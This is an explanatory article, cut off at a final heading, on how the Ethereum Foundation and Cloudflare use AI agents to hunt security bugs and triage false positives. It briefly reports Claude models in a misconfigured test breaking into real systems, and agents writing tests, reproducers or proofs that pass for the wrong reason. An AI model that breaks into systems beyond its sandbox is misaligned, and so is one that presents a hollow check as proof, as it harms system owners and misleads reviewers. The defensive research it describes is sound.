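# How the Ethereum Foundation uses AI agents to find security bugs and sort real ones from false ones

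## What the Foundation's security team reported in July 2026

Ethereum is a public blockchain, a shared record of accounts and transactions that thousands of computers keep and check without a central operator. The Ethereum Foundation funds and coordinates much of the work on Ethereum's core software. Its Protocol Security team looks for flaws in that software before attackers find them. On July 9, 2026, a member of the team described how it uses AI agents for part of the search. An AI agent here is a language model that works on a task over many steps, reading files, writing and running code, and choosing what to try next.

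Baxevanis (2026) wrote *The triage is the product* for Ethereum's software teams and other security researchers who might want to use AI agents to find bugs. His team had run many agents at once against systems software, cryptographic code and contracts (programs stored on the blockchain, which often control money). The agents found real bugs. The one he named, CVE-2026-34219, was a crash that an attacker could trigger remotely in gossipsub, a protocol Ethereum's computers use to pass messages from peer to peer. A CVE number is the standard identifier for a publicly recorded vulnerability.

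Baxevanis was not surprised that agents could find bugs, but he was surprised by how little of the work that took. Most of the work went into telling real bugs from ones that only looked real. Security researchers call this triage, which means deciding whether each reported bug is real, new and serious, and what to do about it. He says researchers used to spend their time coming up with hypotheses and investigating them, and now spend it judging hypotheses in bulk. He writes that the bottleneck "moved from finding bugs to trusting the results", which he thinks is a better place for it.

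### Nodes, validators and clients

A node is a computer that runs Ethereum's software, keeps a copy of the chain and checks each new block of transactions. Some nodes also serve validators, who have deposited ether (the network's currency) in return for the right to propose blocks and vote on blocks proposed by others.

Every node runs two programs. The execution client executes the transactions in a block and computes the new state of every account. The consensus client exchanges votes with other nodes and follows the chain that the validators have agreed on. Validators currently re-execute every block, though the roadmap in the Ethereum Foundation's *EF Protocol* (2026) would eventually let them check a short mathematical proof instead. Until then, if two execution clients compute different results from the same block, their nodes disagree about who owns what.

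Separate teams write competing versions of both programs. Geth, Nethermind, Besu and Reth are execution clients, and Lighthouse and Prysm are consensus clients. Having several versions is meant to limit a bug in one to the nodes that run it.

How well this works depends on how evenly people are spread across the clients. The network treats a block as final once validators holding two-thirds of the deposited ether have voted for it. If a client that serves more than a third of the deposits crashes everywhere at once, blocks stop becoming final, even if the other clients keep working. A faulty client with more than two-thirds would be worse, because its mistake could become final. In August 2025, the newsletter issue *writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime* listed three clients with shares above one-third. Lighthouse had 42.7% of the consensus side, while Geth had about 41% of the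 execution side and Nethermind about 38%, though both execution figures are estimates from self-reports.

Clients can also fail by disagreeing with each other. On November 24, 2016, the Ethereum network split in two at block 2,686,351. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, explained the cause in an alert on the Ethereum Foundation's *Security* page. When a transaction runs out of gas, the fee for computation, clients are supposed to undo its changes to accounts. Geth failed to undo one kind of change, the deletion of empty accounts. A new release of Geth fixed the split. Developers then noticed that Parity, another client at the time, had a narrower version of the same bug, and the new Geth behaved the same way as Parity.

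The Parity detail matters because independent programmers can make the same mistake, and when they do, having several clients gives no protection or warning.

### The team behind the post

The Ethereum Foundation's security team had about ten people, each with a different speciality, according to its own undated page. The Foundation had doubled the team's size by November 2026, The Block reported in *Ethereum Foundation doubles protocol security team* (2026). Fredrik Svantes leads the team's research, according to the crypto news outlet Unchained.

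The security team only recently added agents to its work. The Ethereum Foundation's *Our Responsibilities* describes people reading specifications and client code by hand and continually reviewing upcoming upgrades. The team also runs the Foundation's bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report flaws in Ethereum's specifications, its clients or the compiler for Solidity, the main language for contracts. Team members receive and sort the reports, pay the rewards and coordinate public disclosure.

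The Foundation's security team mostly does not write the clients. In a set of undated slides, team member Bhargava Shastry says his team has breadth, while the client teams have the deep knowledge and fix the bugs. This makes false alarms more harmful, because a wrong report that gets through triage uses up the time of the few people who could be fixing a real bug.

Bounty hunters also use AI. Shastry's *Trust No Single Witness* says that the volume of reports rose sharply as a result, their quality varied more widely, and triage became the bottleneck. Baxevanis makes the same complaint about the team's own agents. The two are colleagues, so Shastry's account isn't independent confirmation, but it does cover reports that the team received from outside.

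### What a fuzzer returns and what an agent returns

Before it had agents, the team already used fuzzers to search for bugs. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program large numbers of generated inputs and checks whether anything goes wrong. The Foundation says fuzzers have found many severe vulnerabilities in Ethereum's software, which client teams patched before anyone could exploit them.

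The kind of testing that Shastry describes makes use of Ethereum's several clients. It generates a test, runs it on about 80 client instances in parallel, and compares hashes (short fingerprints of data) of the resulting accounts and of the steps that produced them. Any mismatch is a candidate, meaning a possible bug that nobody has confirmed yet.

A case from July 2025 shows that the output needs little interpretation. At 01:09 on July 17, a client team committed new code for elliptic-curve arithmetic that contracts can call. The code received points on the curve as pairs of coordinates. When a coordinate was too large to be valid, the code reduced it to a number within range, when it should have rejected the input. About twelve hours later, the nightly run raised an alarm because Geth rejected a malformed point that the other client accepted. If that code had reached the live network, the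 disagreement could have split the chain. The developers merged a fix on July 19, before any release contained the bug.

In testing, an oracle is a reliable way to tell whether a run has passed or failed. Here the oracle is a disagreement between clients, and for a simple fuzzer it is a crash. Neither includes an argument for why the failure matters. A crash comes with a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running when the program stopped, and a person then has to work out whether an attacker could cause the crash and whether it matters.

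Shastry says his oracle cannot detect attacks on the messaging between nodes, because it compares how clients execute transactions. Rules for accepting or rejecting whole blocks are in scope, but they lack a standard format for replaying tests, so the team fuzzes them far too little. The oracle also misses bugs where every client misreads a specification in the same way, because their results still match. He reports that about half of the recent confirmed bounty reports concern networking and almost none concern the execution code that the fuzzer covers best.

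A language model can help with some of this because it can read specifications. Shastry's slides describe a tool that turns the prose of an Ethereum proposal into properties a computer can test, so a misreading shared by all the clients still fails the test. Baxevanis also says agents are good at reading the specification and the code together. The one bug he names is in the networking layer, where the client-comparing fuzzer could not have found it. A new search tool would ideally find bugs like this, though it is a single example and other kinds of fuzzer do test networking code.

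Baxevanis compares an agent to a fuzzer, since both are ways of searching, and locates the difference in what comes back. Along with its suspicion that something is wrong, an agent returns:

- a call chain, the sequence of functions by which an attacker's input supposedly gets to the faulty code
- a claim about the impact
- a suggested severity
- a proof of concept, a small program that makes the claimed failure happen

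A human researcher would otherwise have to work these things out from a fuzzer's crash, so a good agent report saves a great deal of time. A bad report contains all the same parts, but its call chain may pass through a check that would have stopped the attacker, and its severity may be a guess. Baxevanis singles out the working demonstration as the easiest part to trust. People reasonably take running code as proof, but the agent wrote the demonstration as well as the claim, and it may have set up conditions that no attacker could bring about.

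Readers therefore can't rely on the usual sign of a careless report, which is that its author hasn't done the work. A false positive (a reported bug that is not a bug, or that no attacker could trigger) reads as well as a report of a real bug. Baxevanis concludes that people should judge agents by how many of their candidates turn out to be real, not by how many they produce.

### What Baxevanis left out

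He gives neither number for his own team. He also does not say which models the team used, what they cost, how many agents ran or for how long. Apart from the gossipsub crash, he does not identify the "real bugs" or say how many there were.

He explains some of this. He wrote about methods rather than the team's particular set-up because he thinks tools for this kind of work go out of date within weeks. He also declines to publish the team's figures because, he says, figures tied to a specific target would reveal more about the target than about the method. This is a fair point for acceptance rates. He reports that almost nothing survives checking in mature, heavily audited code and that more survives elsewhere, so an average would depend mostly on which code the agents examined.

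It is a weaker reason for withholding the rest. The post's central claim is about where people's time went, and a rough count of hours would have supported it without exposing any particular software. The post gives no such count, so the claim rests on the word of a practitioner who was there. He is probably right, and Shastry's experience with the bounty supports the claim, but nobody outside the team can tell whether triage took 60% of the effort or 95%.

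A more ordinary explanation for the silence about the other bugs is that the details could help an attacker. The Foundation says in its description of the team's duties that security research often stays unpublished for this reason. Some of the bugs may still have been unfixed in July.

Baxevanis also does not mention an outside contractor. On June 10, a month before his post, the audit firm QED announced in *Building Security Agents for the Ethereum Protocol* (2026) that the Foundation had hired it to build specialised security agents. The agents target Lighthouse, Prysm, Geth, Reth and libp2p, the networking library that includes gossipsub. QED plans to look for coding errors, places where a client departs from the specification, and bugs that could make clients disagree. It is unknown whether any of QED's work contributed to what Baxevanis described.

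Baxevanis wrote that later posts would go deeper on individual clients, and that disclosure would "probably" get its own post. No such post appears in the Ethereum Foundation blog's listing for September 7 to November 6, 2026, or among the Foundation's posts on ethereum.org's Spanish-language news page, *Últimas actualizaciones de Ethereum*, for November 19 to December 2. The Foundation's long September statement of its priorities through 2029 does not mention the agents.

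### Where the press went further

Few details were available, and some outlets added their own. According to *Ethereum Foundation deploys AI agents to triage protocol vulnerabilities*, the agents monitor devnets, the temporary networks on which developers rehearse an upgrade, and suppress noisy alerts. Baxevanis describes neither task and says the agents work on a codebase. The team does monitor the live network, run a nightly fuzzer that sends alerts, and replay bounty reports on a devnet, but it uses systems separate from the agents to do so.

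A second article, *Ethereum Foundation patches CVE-2026-34219 after AI agents find gossipsub panic*, says the Foundation's team patched the bug. Baxevanis wrote only that the bug was fixed and that the disclosure credits his team. That article and CoinSpeaker's *AI Agents & Ethereum Protocol Security* both say that all consensus clients depend on the component. Baxevanis did not write "all", and the word could mislead readers, because a protocol can have several implementations and a crash in one does not affect a client that uses another.

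Baxevanis wrote that most candidates are "wrong, duplicate, or out of scope". The headline of The Block's *Ethereum Foundation says AI agents find real bugs* (2026) calls most of them false positives, but a duplicate can be a real bug that somebody else reported first, and a bug outside the team's remit can be real too. The share of reports that are false is therefore smaller than the headline implies, though Baxevanis doesn't say by how much.

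Unchained summarised the contrast with fuzzers well, but it added its own connection between the agents' weakness with multi-step bugs and several of the year's expensive attacks on DeFi, the lending and trading services that run on contracts. The Turkish site CoinTurk then repeated this connection in *Ethereum Foundation, uzaktan tetiklenebilen doğrulayıcı açığını kapattı* without making clear that it came from Unchained. Unchained also linked the experiment to the Foundation's recent staff cuts, but Baxevanis writes nothing about staffing. He presents the agents as a way to cover more ground than his team could by hand.

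## Setting up the agents: dividing the search and recording each claim

The Foundation's security team runs many agents in parallel against one piece of software, so it needs a way to split the search. Telling a single agent to find the bugs in a repository (a project's store of code) works badly. The network company Cloudflare first tried this on its own code. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that one session usefully covers perhaps a tenth of a percent of a 100,000-line repository. By then the agent has filled its context window, the amount of text a language model can work with at once. The software then compresses the earlier text and may drop bugs the agent has already found.

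### Four roles

Baxevanis divides the work into recon, hunting, gap-filling and validation.

Recon starts from an attack surface (the parts of a program that outsiders can send input to) and produces specific hypotheses about what might go wrong there. A hunting agent takes one hypothesis, follows the relevant code path and tries to build a reproducer, which is a self-contained proof of concept.

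Gap-filling agents read the accepted and rejected candidates, write the next batch of hypotheses and track which code the other agents have covered. Cloudflare has a similar stage because its models drifted towards kinds of attack that had already worked for them. It divides each repository into areas and pairs every area with every class of attack, so twelve areas and ten classes would give 120 cells. An agent then queues new hunts for any cells that still seem poorly covered. Baxevanis counts "we looked hard and found nothing" as a real result, but a team can say that only if it has a record of where the agents looked.

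Validation agents independently recheck each candidate, remove duplicates and make a decision. That decision is presumably about which candidates are worth a person's time, since Baxevanis also insists that a person has the final say on what is real and what is a duplicate.

He says Cloudflare's description of its stages helped shape his team's stages, so the similarity between the two is not independent evidence that this is the right way to divide the work.

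### From "audit the decoder" to a testable claim

Baxevanis says recon should not produce instructions like "audit the decoder." A decoder is the code that turns incoming bytes into values a program can use. The instruction names a place to look, but an agent could complete it by reporting that the decoder looks risky, which nobody could check.

In an invented example of a bug, a client accepts greeting messages from its peers, and each message consists of a length field followed by that many bytes of text. The decoder reads the length and passes it on. A later function copies that many bytes, relying on the decoder to have checked that they are there.

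A recon agent would notice that the later function uses a length chosen by a peer without checking it again. It would write down what must be true of that length, how a peer might make it false, and what would prove it. The hunter then only has to check whether any code that runs before the copy compares the length with the number of bytes that arrived. If some code does, the hunter can reject the hypothesis and point to the line. Otherwise, it builds a message with a false length and sends it.

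Baxevanis's team records each candidate in six fields. For the invented bug they might read:

| Field | What the agent must write | The invented bug |
|---|---|---|
| target | The component, and an entry point an attacker can reach | The greeting handler, which accepts messages from any connected peer |
| invariant | The property that must hold | The length is never greater than the number of bytes that follow it |
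| mechanism | The specific way the property might break | The decoder compares the length with a maximum of 1,024, but not with the bytes received |
| success | A failure that anyone can observe | The node crashes on a length of 1,000 followed by 10 bytes |
| reproducer | A self-contained artifact that runs against the real code | A script that starts an unmodified node, connects as a peer and sends that message |
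| dedup | A key that stops two agents chasing the same thing | greeting-handler/length/not-checked-against-input |

Recon can supply the first four fields, and the hunter adds the reproducer. The team does not count a candidate as a finding without one. The success field is important because it requires an agent to specify a crash, a stall or an invalid input that the program accepts, in terms that another agent can test.

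The Foundation's record has no field for severity, although agents suggest one in their write-ups. This keeps guesses about how bad a bug is separate from whether it happens. Before filing anything, a Cloudflare hunter must say who the attacker is and which boundary the attack crosses, details that the Foundation's record covers only in part. Cloudflare says this requirement gets rid of empty reports, such as one that someone with permission to write to a database can write to it.

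The dedup key is probably the weakest of the six fields. One agent might file the invented bug under the decoder, which fails to check the length, and another under the function that crashes. Baxevanis doesn't explain how his team would give both reports the same key. Cloudflare says in its second post, *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), that matching text or file paths was not enough. Having a model compare every pair of reports quickly gets expensive, since 1,000 reports make 499,500 pairs. Cloudflare uses ordinary code to index the files, functions and unusual words in each report and draw up a short list of likely matches. An agent then reads only the short list and judges whether a single fix would close several of the reports.

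### Claiming work through a shared repository

When many hypotheses are open, two agents can easily pick the same one. The Foundation's agents avoid this by leaving notes in a shared repository under version control, which keeps a history of every change. Each agent writes down its claim where the others can see it, does the work and commits the result to the repository. No central process hands out tasks, so the team doesn't have to build or maintain a coordinator.

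Baxevanis took this arrangement from a project that Nicholas Carlini ran at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions.

Each agent worked in its own container, an isolated environment with its own copy of the repository. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the version-control system, git, forced the second to choose another. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its copy, uploaded its own work and deleted the claim. A loop then started a new session in a fresh container. Carlini used no agent to coordinate the others, and the agents usually took whatever problem seemed most obvious next.

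Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working Linux operating system for three processor families, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites. But it relies on GCC, an established compiler, for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, and its output runs less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. By the end, new features often broke old ones. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison quotes a review in which Chris Lattner, known for the LLVM and Clang compiler projects, compared the result to "a competent textbook implementation".

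The claim files worked only while the agents had separate tasks. When hundreds of tests were failing, each agent could take a different one. But compiling Linux was a single large task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of Linux with GCC and only a random selection of files with the new compiler. Each failure could then be traced to particular files, so the agents could work on different ones.

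Bug hunting suits this arrangement better than the Linux task did. Hypotheses are mostly independent, and hunters have no reason to change the code they examine, so they have less to overwrite.

The compiler project's work was easier to test. Carlini put most of his effort into tests and feedback, because agents will solve the wrong problem if the test of success is faulty, and he could draw on existing test suites and on GCC. A bug hunter usually has no such reference and has to write a new test for each claim, so the Foundation could copy Carlini's coordination but not his tests.

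### When agents without a coordinator got stuck

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, tried something similar and gave it up. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes agents of equal status that claimed tasks in a single shared file. Agents had to lock the file before changing it, but some held the lock too long or never released it, and others changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three.

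Each of Carlini's locks covered a single task, while every Cursor agent needed the same file, which could explain the waiting. Even after Lin's team removed the locks, no agent was responsible for the whole project, and the agents made small, safe changes and left the hard problems alone. Cursor then split the agents into planners, which explored the code and created tasks, and workers, which completed the tasks without coordinating with each other. Hundreds of agents could work on one project this way.

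The Foundation's design shares some of this structure, because recon and gap-filling agents write tasks for the hunters, but nobody assigns them. Hard hypotheses could go unclaimed while hunters work through the easy ones, and Baxevanis doesn't say whether that happened. A stale claim is also worse in a bug hunt than in a compiler project, where a failing test reveals an unfinished feature. When a hunter abandons a hypothesis without releasing the claim, the code still looks as if somebody is checking it.

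In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, holding the tools, prompts and computing budget constant. Errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and the system combined their output, but 4.4-fold when the team had a central coordinator. The researchers credit the difference to checks that caught errors before the system combined the results.

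The researchers did not test bug hunting, so the exact figures may not carry over. But if the improvement came from checking, the study supports the Foundation's validation stage more than it supports adding a coordinator. The researchers also found that teams of every kind did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on planning tasks where each step constrained the next. Splitting up the search has drawbacks, and it helps most when the parts are independent.

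### Cloudflare's larger pipeline

Cloudflare does use a central process. In May 2026 it described an eight-stage agent pipeline, which it calls a harness, and said it had pointed Anthropic's Mythos Preview model at more than fifty of its own repositories. Four of the stages (recon, hunt, validate and gapfill) match the Foundation's roles. The other four do the following:

- Dedupe merges reports that have the same root cause.
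- Trace follows a confirmed bug in a shared library into each program that uses the library, and asks whether an attacker's input can get there from outside.
- Feedback turns what the pipeline has learned into new or better hunting tasks.
- Report puts the results into a fixed format. An agent did this in May, but by June an ordinary script had replaced it.

About fifty hunters typically ran at once, each with one class of attack and a hint about where to look. Each hunter could start a few helper agents to explore the code.

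According to the June post, Cloudflare began by running a "skill", a set of written instructions for a coding agent, on one repository. The skill was about 450 lines long. A single run found only about half the bugs that several runs would find, and a crash partway through meant starting again. The company then moved each phase of the skill into its own agent and added a database and an orchestrator, a program that assigns the agents their tasks. Within about six weeks, it could scan 128 repositories.

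Every stage writes to the database as it goes, so a crash loses only the task in progress, and agents don't need to keep the whole investigation in context. Cloudflare found that models start to make things up when the context window fills, so it gives each agent a narrow job and keeps its context below a quarter of the window. The number of workers now ranges from 50 to 200, with a cap on tasks for each repository.

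A hunter that finds something interesting outside its task can start a second hunter to investigate it and continue its own work. About 9% of tasks begin this way. Agents that lack a tool can add it to a wishlist, and the system reruns the task after a person supplies it. The wishlist has received 25,472 entries, including a request for a machine running the FreeBSD operating system to confirm a bug. Cloudflare also connected Semgrep, a tool that scans source code for known patterns, but the hunters went a month without using it.

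Cloudflare checks candidates in two stages. First, a validator inside the discovery pipeline tries to disprove the hunter's claim and cannot file findings of its own. Surviving candidates then go to a separate validation system, which runs on a different model and considers how Cloudflare has deployed the code. Cloudflare argues that a second model won't share all of the first one's mistakes. This is plausible because the company has noticed that different models find different bugs in the same code, but it gives no figures that separate the benefit of a different model from the benefit of a second check. Baxevanis says his team's validation is independent but doesn't say whether it uses another model.

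### Choosing how much to build

The two designs suit different amounts of work. Many agents can work on one target through a shared repository with almost no new software, and the repository's history records what each agent committed and when. Cloudflare has to follow bugs across more than a hundred repositories, resume scans that can take hours and stop one project from using up the budget, all of which would be hard to do with text files.

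An orchestrator can also record a failed task as a success. Cloudflare found that this sometimes happened because a model provider's error message came back as if it were an ordinary answer. In a search for bugs, this error can make code that nobody examined appear to have no known problems. Cloudflare now has its software inspect the text of each response, and it reruns any hunt that ends without findings.

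Cloudflare recommends that teams start with only the recon, hunt and validate stages, with a database to hold the results and a validator that can't file findings. A team should get its prompts working on one repository first, then add a stage when the lack of it slows the work down. Tracing between repositories can wait until more than one matters, and a deduplication agent can wait until duplicates become a burden.

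This is sensible advice for a team with one client to examine. Gap-filling, the Foundation's fourth role, is worth adding when new runs keep searching the same code. Tracing could matter sooner for Ethereum than for many projects, because its clients share libraries such as libp2p, and a fault in a shared library threatens a client only if an outside message can reach the faulty code through that client.

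### "Norms, not scripts"

Baxevanis also advises giving the agents the invariants and the standard for a real finding, not a numbered procedure, because agents with too detailed a script keep following it after the steps stop making sense. He supports this with a study of repository context files, the text files (often named AGENTS.md) that tell a coding agent about a project. By his account, the extra requirements in these files lowered task success and raised cost by over 20%.

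That study, *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Raychev and colleagues, 2026), tested four combinations of agent and model on 300 established programming tasks and on 138 new ones from 12 projects whose developers had written context files. The agents worked with no context file, with one generated by a model or, on the new tasks, with the developers' own. Hidden tests checked whether each solution worked.

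The current version of the paper supports the claim that context files raise costs, but not that they make agents fail more often. Generated files raised the average cost by 20% on the established tasks and 23% on the new ones. Success was 0.5% lower on the established tasks and 2% lower on the new ones, but differences that small could easily be chance (p = 0.87 and 0.37). With the developers' own files, success was 2.4% higher, which could also be chance (p = 0.21). Baxevanis may have read an earlier version of the paper.

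Findings differ even on how context files affect running time and output length. Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, ran OpenAI's Codex agent on 124 small code changes with and without the files. With them, the median running time was about 29% lower and the median output about 17% shorter. The researchers checked a sample of the results to confirm that the agent had made a real attempt, but did not test whether the changes were correct. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested correctness in 288 runs with two agents and found no measurable effect. The near-misses he inspected came from programming mistakes, not from missing facts that a context file could supply.

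None of the three studies tests Baxevanis's recommendation, because they all concern ordinary programming and don't compare a statement of goals with a numbered procedure. The most relevant result is a side observation by Gloaguen and colleagues that agents mostly do what the files tell them. Agents used one software tool 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. An agent given a twelve-step audit procedure would probably carry out all twelve steps, even if some weren't useful.

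Cursor's experience is more relevant, though it comes from practice rather than an experiment. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin reports that constraints worked better than instructions, and that agents given a list of specific things to do focused less on the wider goal. He recommends telling agents only what they couldn't be expected to know, such as how to run a project's tests. Khatri saw a small example of this in a project whose file warned that its full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude ran the full suite less often and tended to finish sooner, though this finding is based on only five tasks.

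Rules that an agent must never break need checks outside the model as well as written instructions. According to *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a system called ContextCov turned written rules into such checks and raised compliance from 67.0% to 88.3%. Cloudflare similarly uses ordinary code to fix the order of the early stages and check that the files named in a report exist, but lets recon agents invent new classes of attack for each project. Baxevanis's advice makes most sense for work like the recon agents', which requires judgement.

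### Making a result repeatable

Baxevanis wants every artifact to include its provenance, a record of what produced it, with what context and against which revision of the code, so that somebody can run the finding again months later. For the invented greeting bug, this would mean keeping the commit, the model and its instructions along with the script that crashes the node. Without the commit, someone who later runs the script and sees no crash can't tell whether a developer fixed the bug or the agent was wrong.

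He also asks for one environment and one way to build and run the software. Otherwise a reproducer might work only because of a compiler setting or library version on the machine where the agent wrote it.

These habits make the test repeatable, but the search can still vary. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and Cloudflare notes that providers change settings even within one version of a model. Running the same hunter again may therefore turn up nothing, which is only weak evidence that the bug isn't real, so it is the reproducer that has to give the same result each time.

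The environment also needs to be cut off from the internet, because these agents write and run attack code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, describes four cases in which a misconfigured test left Claude models online and they broke into real systems. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four.

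## Testing whether a reported bug is real

Baxevanis considers his team's most important rule to be that a candidate doesn't count as a finding until someone who didn't write its reproducer has run it against the real code and seen the failure happen.

To test the invented greeting bug, a colleague would run the script with the false length on another machine. If the node crashes, the candidate becomes a finding; otherwise it fails, however good the write-up was.

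### Why agreement between agents is no substitute

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a search that relied on argument instead. Agarwal had more than 80 agents look for flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Ten of them reviewed one candidate flaw, and all ten confirmed it.

The supposed flaw would have let an attacker decrypt a message by sending altered copies and watching how OpenSSL responded. Some altered copies decrypt to data with valid padding, which is filler in an expected format. The agents assumed that OpenSSL would then recover the message's real key and respond differently than it does to invalid padding. A fresh agent compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases, and the two with wrong keys returned identical values. An altered copy with valid padding still produces a wrong key, so a later integrity check fails just as it does for invalid padding, and the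 attacker learns nothing from the response.

One test succeeded where ten reviews failed because OpenSSL's output depends on its code and input, not on how a report is worded. Adding reviewers helps less than one might expect because language models learn from similar data and tend to make the same mistakes. Agarwal cites research in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

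But an agent usually writes the test too, and a test can pass for the wrong reason. Baxevanis describes three ways his team repeatedly sees this happen. He says agents write a useless test as quickly and confidently as a good one, so the check has to be automatic.

### A crash that users never see

Developers can compile the same program as a debug build, which contains extra checks that help them find mistakes, or as a release build, which leaves out many of those checks so that it runs faster. Users normally get the release build.

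The difference between debug and release builds matters in Rust, the language of the Lighthouse and Reth clients. Suppose a client stores each peer's penalty score in a single byte, which can hold values from 0 to 255, and a message adds 100 to a peer's score of 200. A default debug build panics (stops on an error). In a default release build, the score wraps around to 44 (300 minus 256) and the client keeps running. An agent that tested only the debug build would report a remote crash that doesn't happen in the release build users run.

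Rust's *Behavior not considered unsafe* requires builds with debug assertions to panic on overflow and allows other builds to either panic or wrap. *Integer operations*, from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI's guide to Rust, gives wrapping as the release behaviour. But a project can change these defaults with a separate setting for overflow checks in Rust's build tool, so the person running the test needs the project's own release settings.

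Baxevanis says that nothing crashes in such cases. This rules out the reported crash, but the wrapped value can still do harm. In the invented client, it gives a low penalty score to a peer that should have been banned.

RustSec's *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026), an entry in a database of vulnerabilities in Rust packages, records a serious case of this. The encryption library hpke-rs used a 32-bit counter to compute each message's nonce, a number that must never repeat under the same key. In release builds, the counter silently returned to 0 after 2^32 operations (about 4.3 billion) and the library began to reuse nonces, whereas a debug build would have panicked instead of reusing them. Depending on the cipher, an attacker could then recover or forge messages. RustSec scores the bug at 9.3 out of 10.

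Another RustSec advisory for the same library concerns a subtraction that went below zero. Debug builds panicked at the subtraction, while in release builds the value wrapped and the program aborted after trying to allocate an impossible amount of memory, so the crash was real. A hunter whose crash disappears in the release build should therefore test what the wrapped value does next and, if it does harm, rewrite the success field to describe that harm.

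### A value that no input can produce

Suppose a client receives lists of measurements, each preceded by a count, and one function divides a list's total by its count. If an agent calls that function directly with a count of zero, the unmodified release build crashes on any machine. But every message goes through a parser first, and the parser rejects a count of zero, so no attacker can cause the crash.

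This candidate satisfies the reproducer rule if "the real code" can mean any function in the program. The target field in the team's record excludes such candidates by requiring an entry point that an attacker can reach. A test that sends the zero in a network message would fail immediately because the parser would reject the message.

Fuzzing has the same problem when the target is a library. A library cannot run by itself, so the fuzzer needs a test harness, a small program that turns the generated bytes into calls to the library. Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* that as many as 94% of the crash reports in earlier work were false. Maintainers told them about reports that had convincing crash traces but came from faults in the harness.

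The QuartetFuzz system has a precise rule for such cases. It treats a crash in a library as within the threat model only if a harness that correctly uses only the library's public functions can cause a crash at the same line of code. This is a good rule for Ethereum clients too, with network messages in place of public functions, although reading the code doesn't always show whether such a harness exists.

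Reading the code catches many of these mistakes if the agent can follow it from file to file. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) tested this on security alerts from C and C++ projects. An agent identified 95.5% of the false positives, while the same model with an ordinary prompt identified 36.4%. When the researchers stopped the agent from moving between files, its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 44.0%, and it returned "unknown" in the cases it now missed. In the invented example, too, the function that divides and the parser that rejects zero could easily be in different files.

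Sometimes the code and documentation given to the agent do not include the condition that determines whether a bug is real. *FuzzAgent* (2026) describes a crash that looked like a library bug. The harness had broken none of the rules in the model's summary of the library, which was accurate, but it had violated a condition that the summary did not cover. The paper recommends examining the running program's state at the crash to decide what the model should read next.

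A test that sets an internal value by hand can still be valid. Triggering the hpke-rs bug through ordinary use takes 4.3 billion operations, or about 72 minutes at a million per second. A tester could save that time by setting the counter to its last value and performing one more operation. This shortcut is sound because ordinary use would eventually bring the counter to that value, whereas no message can deliver a zero count. A hunter that sets an internal value should have to show how real inputs lead to it.

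Faulty harnesses can also hide real bugs. Sheng and colleagues repaired defective harnesses already in use, which exposed two library bugs, including one in OpenSSL that was more than 25 years old. A team that wants to treat finding no bugs as a result therefore also has to check the tests that found nothing.

### A proof that allows the bug

Formal verification uses software to check a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property for every input. The software can confirm that the proof follows from its assumptions, but not that the proved statement is the one somebody meant to prove.

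A contract might have a function withdraw(b, a), where b is an account's balance, a is the amount requested and the result is the new balance. All three have a type that allows only non-negative whole numbers. The author wants to prove that nobody can withdraw more than they have.

| Statement to prove, for every b and a | Code that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| The result is at least 0 | Any code that returns a balance, because the type has no negative values |
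| If a ≤ b, the result is b − a | Code that handles valid requests correctly and does anything at all with excessive ones |
| If a ≤ b, the result is b − a; if a > b, the contract rejects the request and the balance stays b | Only code that handles both cases correctly |

Suppose the code subtracts without first comparing the withdrawal with the balance. Ethereum's arithmetic uses 256-bit numbers, so withdrawing 7 from a balance of 5 wraps around to 2^256 − 2, leaving the account with a huge balance. The first statement is still true, and so is the second, because it covers only valid requests. Only the third fails, which exposes the bug.

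An easy way to catch the first two is to break the code on purpose and run the proof again. If the proof still succeeds with the comparison deleted, the statement it proves never depended on the comparison.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) covers security software that AI agents wrote in Ada/SPARK, a language with a built-in prover. One program implemented FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme that comes in several sizes. A routine packed two bits into each number, which is right for the smallest size but wrong for the larger ones. Every proof passed, and so did the tests for the smallest size. Only tests that compared the program's output for the larger sizes with published correct answers revealed the agents' mistake.

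People make such mistakes too. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) describes one in libcrux, an encryption library from Cryspen (the CE Labs of the title). One step in the library multiplies a number by 3,329, divides by a power of two and rounds to the nearest whole number. To round correctly, it should add half the divisor before dividing. The specification instead added 1,664, the right constant for the reverse step, which divides by 3,329. With a divisor of 2, an input of 0 therefore came out as 832. The program used the correct constant, so it did not match its specification, but the build accepted, without checking it, the proof meant to show that the two matched.

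Symbolic Software also found a false supporting statement that 12-bit values (0 to 4,095) fit into a single bit. The default build skipped the check for this statement too. Symbolic Software was in a public dispute with Cryspen when it published this, but the arithmetic is easy to verify.

A successful build is weak evidence for a formal result, even when the prover runs. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) examines agent-written proofs about the memory safety of a hashing program. All six files rebuilt cleanly, and none contained the keyword that marks a skipped proof, yet they relied on an unproved helper in an installed library. Reviewers triaging a formal result have to check the statement, its assumptions and anything the build leaves unchecked.

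### The proved model and the deployed bytecode

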